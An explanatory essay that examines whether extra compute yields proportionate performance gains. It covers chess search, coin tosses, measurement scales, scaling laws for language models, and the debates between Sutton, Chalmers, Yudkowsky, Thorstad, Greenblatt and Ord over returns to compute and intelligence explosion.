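# Does more compute bring proportionate gains in every kind of task?

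## Compute, task environments and what a proportionate gain would be

How well an AI system does a task depends partly on its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. How much compute matters varies enormously between tasks. Its effect is close to its strongest in chess and close to its weakest in guessing coin tosses.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network to play chess, then varied how much it searched, meaning how many lines of play it explored before each move. The network stayed the same. Without search, its rating was 1,658 on the Elo scale used in competitive chess (explained below). The rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches a move and to 3,251 with 100,000, which took under five seconds.

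By contrast, more compute does not improve guesses about a fair coin. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people and counted heads 50.0% of the time. A program that calls heads is right half the time whether it answers immediately or runs for a week first.

A coin toss obeys ordinary mechanics, so its outcome can be calculated in principle, but it depends on tiny differences in force, spin and starting position that the guesser hasn't measured. Bartoš and colleagues found that coins landed on the side they started from 50.8% of the time. A guesser who sees the coin beforehand can use this to gain 0.8 of a percentage point over chance with almost no computation, but more computation won't help further without better measurements.

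### Forms of compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers use training compute once, to make a model. The model uses inference compute each time it works on a task. Inference compute can go into longer reasoning, where each step builds on the last, or into several parallel attempts, which then require a way to pick the best one.

Braun's chess project used both training and inference compute. Training took two and a half days on eight graphics processors and, by Braun's estimate, about 100 billion search simulations. Inference compute was used to search before each move. The deeper searches ran partly in parallel. At 100,000 searches a move, sixteen ran at a time, each choosing its path without the pending results of the others, so the gain at that level comes from more searches that are slightly less informed.

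Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero's method, in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of search. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the inference compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, until there was no search left to cut.

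### Task environments

A task environment is what a system acts in and is scored by. It consists of the rules, what the system can observe, how quickly and clearly feedback arrives, and who else is acting. Chess suits added compute about as well as any environment could, because both players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance. Someone guessing a coin flip can't observe what determines the result, so for the guesser an unobserved cause is no different from a random one.

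Speed of feedback matters because a system can only learn from results it has. Braun's program finished 3.25 million games in its two and a half days of training. An oil company gets results one well at a time, and Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimate in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that an onshore well costs $4.9 million to $8.3 million.

The verifier also matters. This is whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a judge. In chess, the rules do this as long as games are played to the end. An earlier version of Braun's system cut off very long games and used a shallow search to estimate their results. At the worst point, 27–32% of games hit the length limit, and 36–38% of the new training positions carried an estimated result. The program became bad at finishing won games, which led to more unfinished games and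 more unreliable labels. Training continued to use compute throughout, and some of that compute made the player worse.

In competitive tasks, the gain from more compute also depends on how much the opponent has. Jones found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. By that rule, if both players double their compute, the win rate stays the same because the ratio between them hasn't changed, even though both play better.

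### Elasticity, and four shapes of curve

Elasticity is the percentage change in performance P for a one per cent change in compute C, or d ln P / d ln C. An elasticity of 1 is a proportionate gain, meaning that ten times the compute gives ten times the performance on the chosen scale. Curves of performance against compute have four basic shapes.

| Shape | Formula | Effect of ten times the compute | Elasticity |
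|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | P = aC | multiplies P by 10 | 1 |
| Power law | P = aC^γ | multiplies P by 10^γ | γ, the same everywhere |
| Logarithmic | P = a + b log₁₀ C | adds b | falls as P rises |
| S-shaped | flat, then steep, then flat | depends on the starting point | changes along the curve |

In a power law, the compute needed for a given gain depends heavily on the exponent γ. Doubling performance takes four times the compute if γ is 0.5, but 2^20 times, or about a million, if γ is 0.05. A power law with an exponent that small is hard to tell from a logarithmic curve unless the data span a very wide range of compute. Thompson and colleagues fitted both to the same record of chess programs, and both fitted well.

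### The verdict depends on the scale

Suppose that ten times the compute takes a system from 90% success to 99%. Is that a proportionate gain?

| Scale | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 99% | multiplied by 1.1 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | divided by 10 |
| Odds of success | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | multiplied by 11 |
| Elo lead over a fixed opponent | 382 points | 798 points | about 416 points added |

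The return on extra compute looks very poor when measured by success rate, but it is exactly proportionate when measured by error rate and slightly better than proportionate when measured by odds. All three measures are valid. Someone who is paid per completed job will look at the success rate, while someone who has to clean up after every failure has good reason to care about the error rate.

The Elo row needs explaining. An Elo rating means something only in relation to other ratings: the gap between two players predicts the score between them, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points predicts 64% of the points for the stronger player, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In other words,

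Elo lead = 400 × log₁₀(odds).

Only gaps between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at perfect play, so any weaker player has a negative rating. Percentage rises in a rating are therefore meaningless. The 416 points in the table would be a 30% rise against an opponent rated 1,000 and a 12% rise against one rated 3,000.

The choice of scale can distort estimates of how much compute helps. For chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. They also estimated the elasticity of the rating itself at 0.05, which makes the gain look negligible. But 242 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four, and the elasticity of those odds is 0.6. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction about any game, but it would reduce the 0.05 further and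 leave the 0.6 unchanged.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings in the board games Connect Four and Pentago rose with the logarithm of training compute. A rating is itself the logarithm of playing strength, a number assigned to each player so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Playing strength therefore rose as a power law in compute, so "logarithmic returns" and "a power law" can describe the same result.

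The choice of scale can also make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how this happens with pass-or-fail benchmarks, which record only whether an underlying score has cleared a threshold. If a problem has ten independent steps that must all be right, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% lifts the share of solved problems from 11% to 60%. But the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points to sharp transitions that researchers have also observed in continuous measures during single training runs.

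### The S-curve of a single task

A simple model describes how the chance of completing a single pass-or-fail task changes with compute. It starts from a toy game, which Jones credits to Paul Christiano, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws C numbers and the other draws D, each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability C / (C + D), or odds of C to D. Jones noticed that the trained Hex players behaved much like this, but the evidence comes only from Hex, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

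Now put a task in the opponent's place, with D standing for its difficulty. The odds of success are then proportional to compute. Real systems need not be so tidy, since extra compute may largely repeat work already done, or may open up approaches that smaller budgets cannot reach. An exponent k allows for both:

odds of success = constant × C^k.

Doubling compute multiplies the odds by 2^k. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, fit a curve of this form to the average scores of current AI agents. Writing p for the probability of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), and solving for p gives

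p = constant × C^k / (1 + constant × C^k),

which is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near one.

With k = 1, doubling compute doubles the odds of success. A 2% chance rises to about 4%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 98% chance to 99%, gains of roughly 2, 17 and 1 percentage points.

The elasticity of the success rate along this curve is k(1 − p). When k = 1, doubling compute raises a 2% success rate to nearly 4%, which is an almost proportionate gain. Near the top of the curve, the elasticity is close to zero, but each doubling halves the error rate. The same system on the same task can therefore show proportionate gains in successes early on and proportionate cuts in errors later.

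To go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, say from a 10% chance of success to a 90% chance, the odds have to grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. This takes 81^(1/k) times the compute: 81 times if k = 1, 9 times if k = 2, and 6,561 times if k = 0.5. The figure of 81 is familiar in biochemistry, where the same formula is called the Hill function. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* recounts that the formula began as a description of how oxygen binds to haemoglobin.

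The task's responsive range is this stretch of compute, over which its score moves from near failure to near success. Compute and success are closely related within the range but appear almost unrelated outside it. With k = 1 again, if the whole 81-fold stretch is shifted upward by a factor of a thousand, success rises only from 99.1% to 99.99%. If it is shifted downward by the same factor, success rises from 0.01% to 0.9%. A test with a hundred attempts would probably not detect either change. Two researchers could therefore study the same task with the same kind of system, and one could find a strong correlation between compute and success while the other found almost none, simply because their compute budgets fell on different parts of the curve.

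The range also moves with the difficulty of the task. In Jones's experiments, each step up in board size quadrupled the training compute that a Hex player needed to beat random play and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Over the six steps from a three-by-three board to a nine-by-nine one, the compute needed rose about 4,000 times for better-than-random play and almost 120,000 times for perfect play. An amount of compute that is more than enough for a small board may therefore bring no improvement on a large one.

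In the simple model, the odds keep rising forever as compute grows. The Hex results differ because perfect play is a ceiling, and past it extra compute adds nothing on any scale. Other environments have lower ceilings. The coin guesser can be right only 50% of the time, or 50.8% if it sees the coin before the toss, and k is effectively zero from the start.

### Three views

People who disagree about what more compute can achieve often disagree about which of these curves is typical, and on which scale. One view holds that compute helps with almost any task, so a system with enough of it will improve nearly everywhere. Another accepts that compute helps everywhere but holds that each further gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. A third holds that the task environment determines whether compute helps at all, and that many of the tasks people care about are more like the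 coin than the chessboard.

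## The view that compute helps with almost any task

The best-known argument for this view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the task.

His explanation starts with the falling price of computation. If computers never got faster, the main way to improve a program would be to add knowledge, such as a grandmaster's rules of thumb. But far more computation becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and programs full of hand-built knowledge tend to be poorly suited to using it.

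Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with learning by self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entries that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Neural networks later used even less human knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

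Sutton writes that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Search mostly uses inference compute, and learning uses training compute.

The history is good evidence about which methods win, but weaker evidence about how much each extra unit of compute improves results, because one method can overtake another while both improve slowly. All four cases also have unusually good feedback: games have winners, and people can transcribe recordings and label photographs. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this holds. Sutton gives a partial answer in his essay. He thinks the outside world is endlessly complex, so hand-built descriptions of objects, space or other agents will always fall short, and only methods that discover the complexity for themselves can handle it. That is a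 reason to expect learning to beat hand-written rules in messy fields too, though both might do badly there.

### One objective, many skills

Each of Sutton's cases needed its own system. A chess program can't transcribe speech, so giving it more compute doesn't improve speech recognition. A single language model can handle many kinds of task, because developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and people can write down nearly any problem together with its solution.

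A model has to multiply to predict what follows "37 × 48 =". It has to follow the mathematics to predict the end of a proof, and know some medicine to predict a doctor's conclusion from a list of symptoms. The single objective of predicting text rewards all of these skills, so compute spent on better prediction could improve them all at once. The model's abilities are also not obviously limited to those of the people who wrote the text. A chemist reporting the yield of a reaction copies it from an instrument, but a model predicting that number has to work it out from the description of the experiment.

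This argument has two gaps. First, training reduces the average error over all the words in a large collection, and that average can fall even if a particular skill doesn't improve. Second, the text may not contain the information a task requires. A written record of coin tosses is as unpredictable as the tosses, and a transcript of a negotiation leaves out most of what the negotiators noticed about each other. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests that the skills have something in common, but it doesn't show that the pattern extends to work that nobody writes down.

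### Returns on intelligence

If compute improves an AI system's work on nearly everything, it should also improve its work on designing AI systems, and the improved systems could then design still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good called this possibility an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) identified the premise that the argument most depends on and named it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

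Chalmers's percentages show how much depends on whether gains are proportionate. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers also distinguishes two ways one ability can depend on another. Ability G *strictly tracks* ability H if any increase in G multiplies H by at least the same factor, which means an elasticity of 1 or more. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, a large enough increase in G will take H past it. Logarithmic returns meet only the loose condition, and guessing coin tosses meets neither. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires the strict relation only between a system's ability and its ability to build successors. The loose relation is enough for everything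 else, such as science or diplomacy. The claim that compute helps with almost any task is also a claim about loose tracking, with compute in the place of G, so it can be true even if the returns are very poor.

The thesis is about intelligence, and Chalmers didn't assume that hardware supplies it. He thought that software was the main bottleneck in AI and that hardware trends were a poor guide. His evidence for the thesis is also thin. He suggests that Alan Turing's design abilities were only modestly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the paper and regretted that none had concentrated on the thesis, since his argument may largely depend on it.

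Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the same issue as one of returns on investment. When an AI system works on improving itself, the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, but it would have died out if that average had been slightly below 1.

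Yudkowsky himself describes the pessimistic case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". If most tasks need exponentially more computing power for each linear gain, an AI that invests work w in improving itself gets back only log(w). With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the next return only to 6.915, so the process has nearly stopped.

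Yudkowsky expects much larger returns, partly because of how human intelligence evolved and partly because human minds look far from optimal. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people do computer science with brains adapted to making bows and arrows and outwitting one another. If human minds fall well short of the best possible design, he sees no reason why improvement should suddenly get harder just above the human level. This is a reasonable argument that there is room for improvement, but it doesn't settle what resources that improvement would require. He also expects most of the improvement to come from better algorithms, which extra hardware would make more valuable, so his case for returns on compute alone is weaker than his case for returns on intelligence.

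### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the record contradicts such hopes, because computing capacity has grown exponentially for decades while performance on nearly every measured task has grown linearly at best. He relies on the survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, separately published a similar objection. Chess ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while hardware improved exponentially, and efforts to use computing power to improve health seem to have met sharply diminishing returns.

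Thorstad points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, which he thinks few readers will believe. Anyone who does believe it has to explain what they mean by "intelligence" and why that kind of intelligence would bring a proportionate ability to design better machines.

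He anticipates the reply that these are the wrong performance measures, and asks for others that show consistent exponential growth. One such measure in chess is the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which grow exponentially as a player's Elo rating rises linearly. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found for chess, 33 million times the compute would correspond to about 1,800 more Elo points, which multiplies the odds by about 35,000.

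So "linear at best" is wrong for chess if the measure is odds. But Thorstad's more basic claim, that performance grows less than in proportion to compute, still holds, because 35,000 is only about a thousandth of 33 million. Better programs also contributed to the rise in chess ratings, so the gain from hardware alone was probably smaller. And converting ratings to odds doesn't change the result in a field where people already care about the linear measure. Chalmers noted the general difficulty in 2010. If his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

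Yudkowsky's position supports a different reply to Thorstad, although he wrote a decade earlier. He says he doesn't rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, because an AI looking for the best return would improve its own code before it waited for new chips. Slow returns on hardware would then be weak evidence about returns on better algorithms. This reply defends the intelligence explosion against Thorstad's evidence, but it gives up much of the claim that compute helps with almost any task.

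Chalmers also points out that diminishing returns to intelligence needn't prevent large effects if systems become much faster at the same time. In his reply to critics, he imagines a being that does in one second what took hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project five years. Whether speed helps that much depends on how much of the work is thinking. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

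Thorstad makes two further objections to the Turing example, and both seem right. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about whether high returns would last. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. The proportionality thesis remains possible, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. The weaker claim, that enough extra compute helps with nearly any task, doesn't depend on that thesis.

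### What a small gain in reliability is worth

Diminishing returns on a test can also understate the practical value of a gain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this out for tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing t steps is p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

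H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps completed with a 50% chance | Steps completed with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 105 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 1,054 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks feasible, whereas sceptics usually cite it to show that errors accumulate and ruin long tasks. To double the task length from 16 steps to 32, a model has to raise its accuracy per step from 95.8% to 97.9%. The next doubling takes only about one more point. Task length can therefore grow exponentially at a steady rate even if gains on short tests shrink every year. If buyers pay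 for AI work as employers pay for human work, according to how long it would take a person, most of the money is in the longer tasks.

The extra accuracy still takes just as much compute, though. When accuracy is close to 100%, task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so doubling the length means halving the errors. If halving the errors takes ten times the compute, so does doubling the length. The formula shows why a small gain in accuracy may be worth a lot of compute, but the amount needed has to be measured.

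It also assumes that every step is equally hard, that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, which is rarely true of real projects. If one step in a long task has a 20% chance of success, the whole task has at most a 20% chance, even if every other step is perfect.

Sinha and colleagues tested the constant-accuracy assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, only to repeat these steps without a mistake. They tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and told the models to answer without intermediate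 reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, the largest Qwen3 model, the chance of a fully correct run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model's accuracy must have averaged about 95% or less.

Larger models lasted considerably longer, even where a smaller one was already close to perfect on the first turn. The improvement with size did not appear to level off, although Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per family and declined to fit a formula to so few. Since a larger model of this kind does more arithmetic for every word, this is direct evidence that compute can bring gains a short test would miss. How the compute was used also mattered, since combining the outputs of several parallel runs did not reproduce the gains from a larger model.

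Accuracy fell during a run partly because the models reacted to their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and the more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the history also reduced accuracy. Larger models were no less prone to copying their own errors.

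Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. When models had to carry out many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, failed at even four, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 with reasoning did best in the 2025 test, completing more than 2,100 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. These returns on inference compute are very large, but the task had exact rules, complete information and no surprises.

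### What ten times the effective compute buys

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the returns to compute for skilled work in general, once AI systems have fully taken over AI research. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would allow three times as many copies of the system, running 1.25 times as fast, and would raise each copy's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. In an alternative version based on rank, each tenfold increase improves a system's place among professionals by a factor of 20. He thinks this version may fit better around the level of the top humans but becomes too pessimistic beyond it.

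If ability in a profession follows the usual bell curve, equal gains in standard deviations produce accelerating gains in rank. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations takes a median worker into the top 12%, a second equal gain takes that worker to roughly the top 1 in 120, and a third to the top 1 in 6,000. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of standard deviations, so returns are logarithmic on that scale.

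The evidence behind the figure is rough. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, using perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The gap was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics. Greenblatt gets higher figures from Go and from the correlation between brain size and IQ, and says his own estimate has "huge error bars". Exams and programming contests also have clear answers, so extending these results to whole professions is a large step.

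Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the operations, effective compute has risen tenfold with no new hardware. Greenblatt is estimating returns on this kind of software progress, and he has since stressed that adding raw hardware would give somewhat different results. Algorithmic research often makes a system faster or cheaper without making it more capable, which is partly why he counts all three gains together. He has also said that his figures for systems at the current level would probably be substantially lower. His figure of 1.2 standard deviations therefore can't be used to estimate the gain from ten times as many chips today.

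He also does not expect extra ability to matter equally in every field. In AI research, the best scientists achieve far more than the median ones, so he expects returns to ability to continue for some way past the human range. In other fields, being six standard deviations better than the best person might make little difference. In defense of the broad view, he argues that a capable system can often reach its goal another way, so a task on which intelligence barely helps may not hold it back much.

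### Predictions that could fail

This view is so broad that its supporters can explain away almost any failure by saying that the system needed more compute. A fair test would use tasks on which systems already succeed some of the time. A score near zero may only mean that there is still too little compute to make a difference, but once systems succeed on a fair share of attempts, more compute should raise the success rate. A task that stayed at 40% through several tenfold increases in compute, with no known ceiling at that level, would be a counterexample. If many important tasks behaved this way, the claim about "almost any task" would be false.

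Sutton's version would be hard to defend if hand-built methods kept their lead for decades in a field where researchers had plenty of computation and had seriously tried to use it. The argument from text prediction implies that more training should improve skills that nobody specifically trained for, so it would look much weaker if models stopped improving except on tasks with an automatic grader. And if models kept getting more accurate on single steps but could not finish longer tasks, small gains in reliability would not be compounding as Sinha and colleagues describe.

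Yudkowsky makes a sharper prediction, which he calls "bottleneck or breakthrough". He expects a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to take off quickly. He sees only a narrow range of slow, steady progress between the two, and expects any system in that range to be moving towards take-off. If AI systems improved themselves without outside help for a long time, and neither stalled nor sped up, that would be strong evidence against his view.

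## The view that every further gain costs a multiple of the last

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that compute could help with nearly every task and still be a very inefficient way to improve. He accepts that language models have improved remarkably as developers gave them more compute, but he thinks the returns have been very poor because each visible step forward took many times the compute of the step before.

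Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and people noticed a clear improvement each time. Ord replies that anyone who puts in 70 times the resources would hope for a noticeable improvement, and that in most fields a method that kept needing such increases would count as a failure to scale.

### The 2020 scaling law

His main evidence comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured each model's loss, which is a penalty for predicting the next token badly. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text the model hadn't seen. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3 nats.

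When they divided compute in the best way between model size and training, loss L fell as a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

The trend held over about eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Ord finds the same ratio in the original chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. He thinks the chart misleads people because both axes are logarithmic and each is stretched to fit the data, which makes a very shallow decline look steep.

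Ord then defines accuracy as 1/L, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power rather than exponentially, but in practice that power is rarely above 3.

He thinks better algorithms don't change this. He cites estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which together multiply effective compute by about 12 a year. But if the next gain used to take 70 times the compute, it still does, even though the starting point now takes less compute to reach.

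If compute grows 12-fold a year, though, a millionfold increase takes only about five and a half years. Ord's paradox is that progress can be fast per year even when it is very slow per unit of compute.

### A floor under the loss

Halving the loss may be the wrong target, because the loss on real text can't reach zero. Even a perfect reader can't predict every next word, since the writer could have continued in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend would therefore have to level off. They guessed that this would happen at or before a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, but warned that the estimate was highly uncertain.

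They also suggested that the distance from the floor is a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every text. Every model's loss goes up by the same amount, so any percentage improvement looks smaller, although no model has become worse. Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating distorts percentages in the same way.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built the floor into their formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted

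L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor. The other two are the penalties for having a limited model and limited training data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer has to divide compute between reducing one penalty and reducing the other. With the best division, the excess over the floor falls as C^(−0.154), since 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154. Halving the excess then takes about 90 times the compute.

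*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text, with a floor of about 1.87. In that fit, halving the excess over that floor takes about 50 times the compute.

| What is halved | Exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Excess loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | about 90 times |
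| Excess loss, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.176 | about 50 times |

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By their formula, its loss is about 1.94, of which 1.69 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Halving the excess loss, the 0.25 above that floor, would take 90 times the compute, and no amount of compute could halve the total. One per cent more compute cuts Chinchilla's total loss by about 0.02% and its excess loss by about 0.15%. The returns at this point are even worse than Ord claims when measured by total loss, as he does, but much better, though still far from proportionate, when measured by excess loss, as Kaplan and colleagues recommend.

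Ord also argues that the 2022 results make the outlook worse. Because the curve of loss against compute isn't quite straight on logarithmic axes, he concludes that the compute needed grows faster than any power law. But a floor on the loss bends the curve this way even if the loss above the floor follows an exact power law. Hoffmann and colleagues left the curvature they saw for future work, so the floor may not explain all of it.

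*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind the formula and found that the published coefficients fit it badly, partly because of rounding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate still holds. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The factor of 90 is therefore a rough estimate for models near the sizes tested and a poor basis for forecasts about models thousands of times larger.

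Better training methods might also raise the exponents, as Hoffmann and colleagues urge. They cite theoretical results that suggest one half for each, at least in simple cases. If both reached one half, halving the excess would take 16 times the compute instead of 90 times. Ord's argument about algorithms does not cover this kind of progress.

### What lower loss is worth

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss makes models better at the tasks people care about. They compared the steady fall in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which new technologies are behind it.

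Because loss is an average, it can barely change while one skill improves greatly. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a calculation, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.002, about 0.1% of Chinchilla's loss.

Chinchilla is an example of a small change in loss going with a larger change in performance. It used about the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less data. By the 2022 formula, Gopher's loss is 1.99, 3% above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. By the same formula, a developer would otherwise need about four times the compute to cut the excess loss this much. A gain of seven points for four times the compute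 is larger than the change in loss suggests, but well short of proportionate, whether measured in right answers or errors.

Ord concedes that real-world effects may scale much better than the usual measures of quality, and that even a method that scales badly can be a good investment if the payoff is large enough. Early supporters of scaling saw that developers could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had used, and that a system able to do more than half of all human work would repay enormous costs. If revenue rises faster than spending, every developer has reason to invest as much as possible, which might also explain why there are so few developers.

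The scaling laws show how much compute it takes to lower loss, but deciding whether that compute is worth buying also requires knowing what lower loss is worth. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Ord whether the value of AI systems might be rising exponentially along with their costs. If a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, the added value can't make up for costs that more than double. The reader thought this account of value was too simple, but had no measurements to replace it.

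### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In later essays, Ord makes a similar argument about reasoning models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a verifier rewards it for correct answers.

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out what Ord concluded from them:

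| Compute multiplied by 100 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | about 20% | about 80% | 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% | about 66% | 10,000 times |

In the simple model where the odds of success grow as C^k, these figures correspond to a k of about 0.6 for inference and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Users who want the benefit must pay for that longer reasoning every time, while the developer can spread the cost of training over all users.

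A straight line on such a chart doesn't prove that returns are logarithmic in general. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord notes that accuracy can't go above 100%, so the line has to be the middle of an S-curve. He adds that a model trying answers by brute force could produce a similar line. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise it wouldn't have taken so long to develop.

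Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, agrees that harder tasks often need more reasoning and that more inference often improves results more cheaply than more reinforcement learning. But it considers the factor of 10,000 unreliable, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and the slopes come from a few data points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller amounts of compute than o1 used. If this holds at larger scales, better algorithms can reduce both the compute needed to start making gains and the multiple of compute needed for each further gain.

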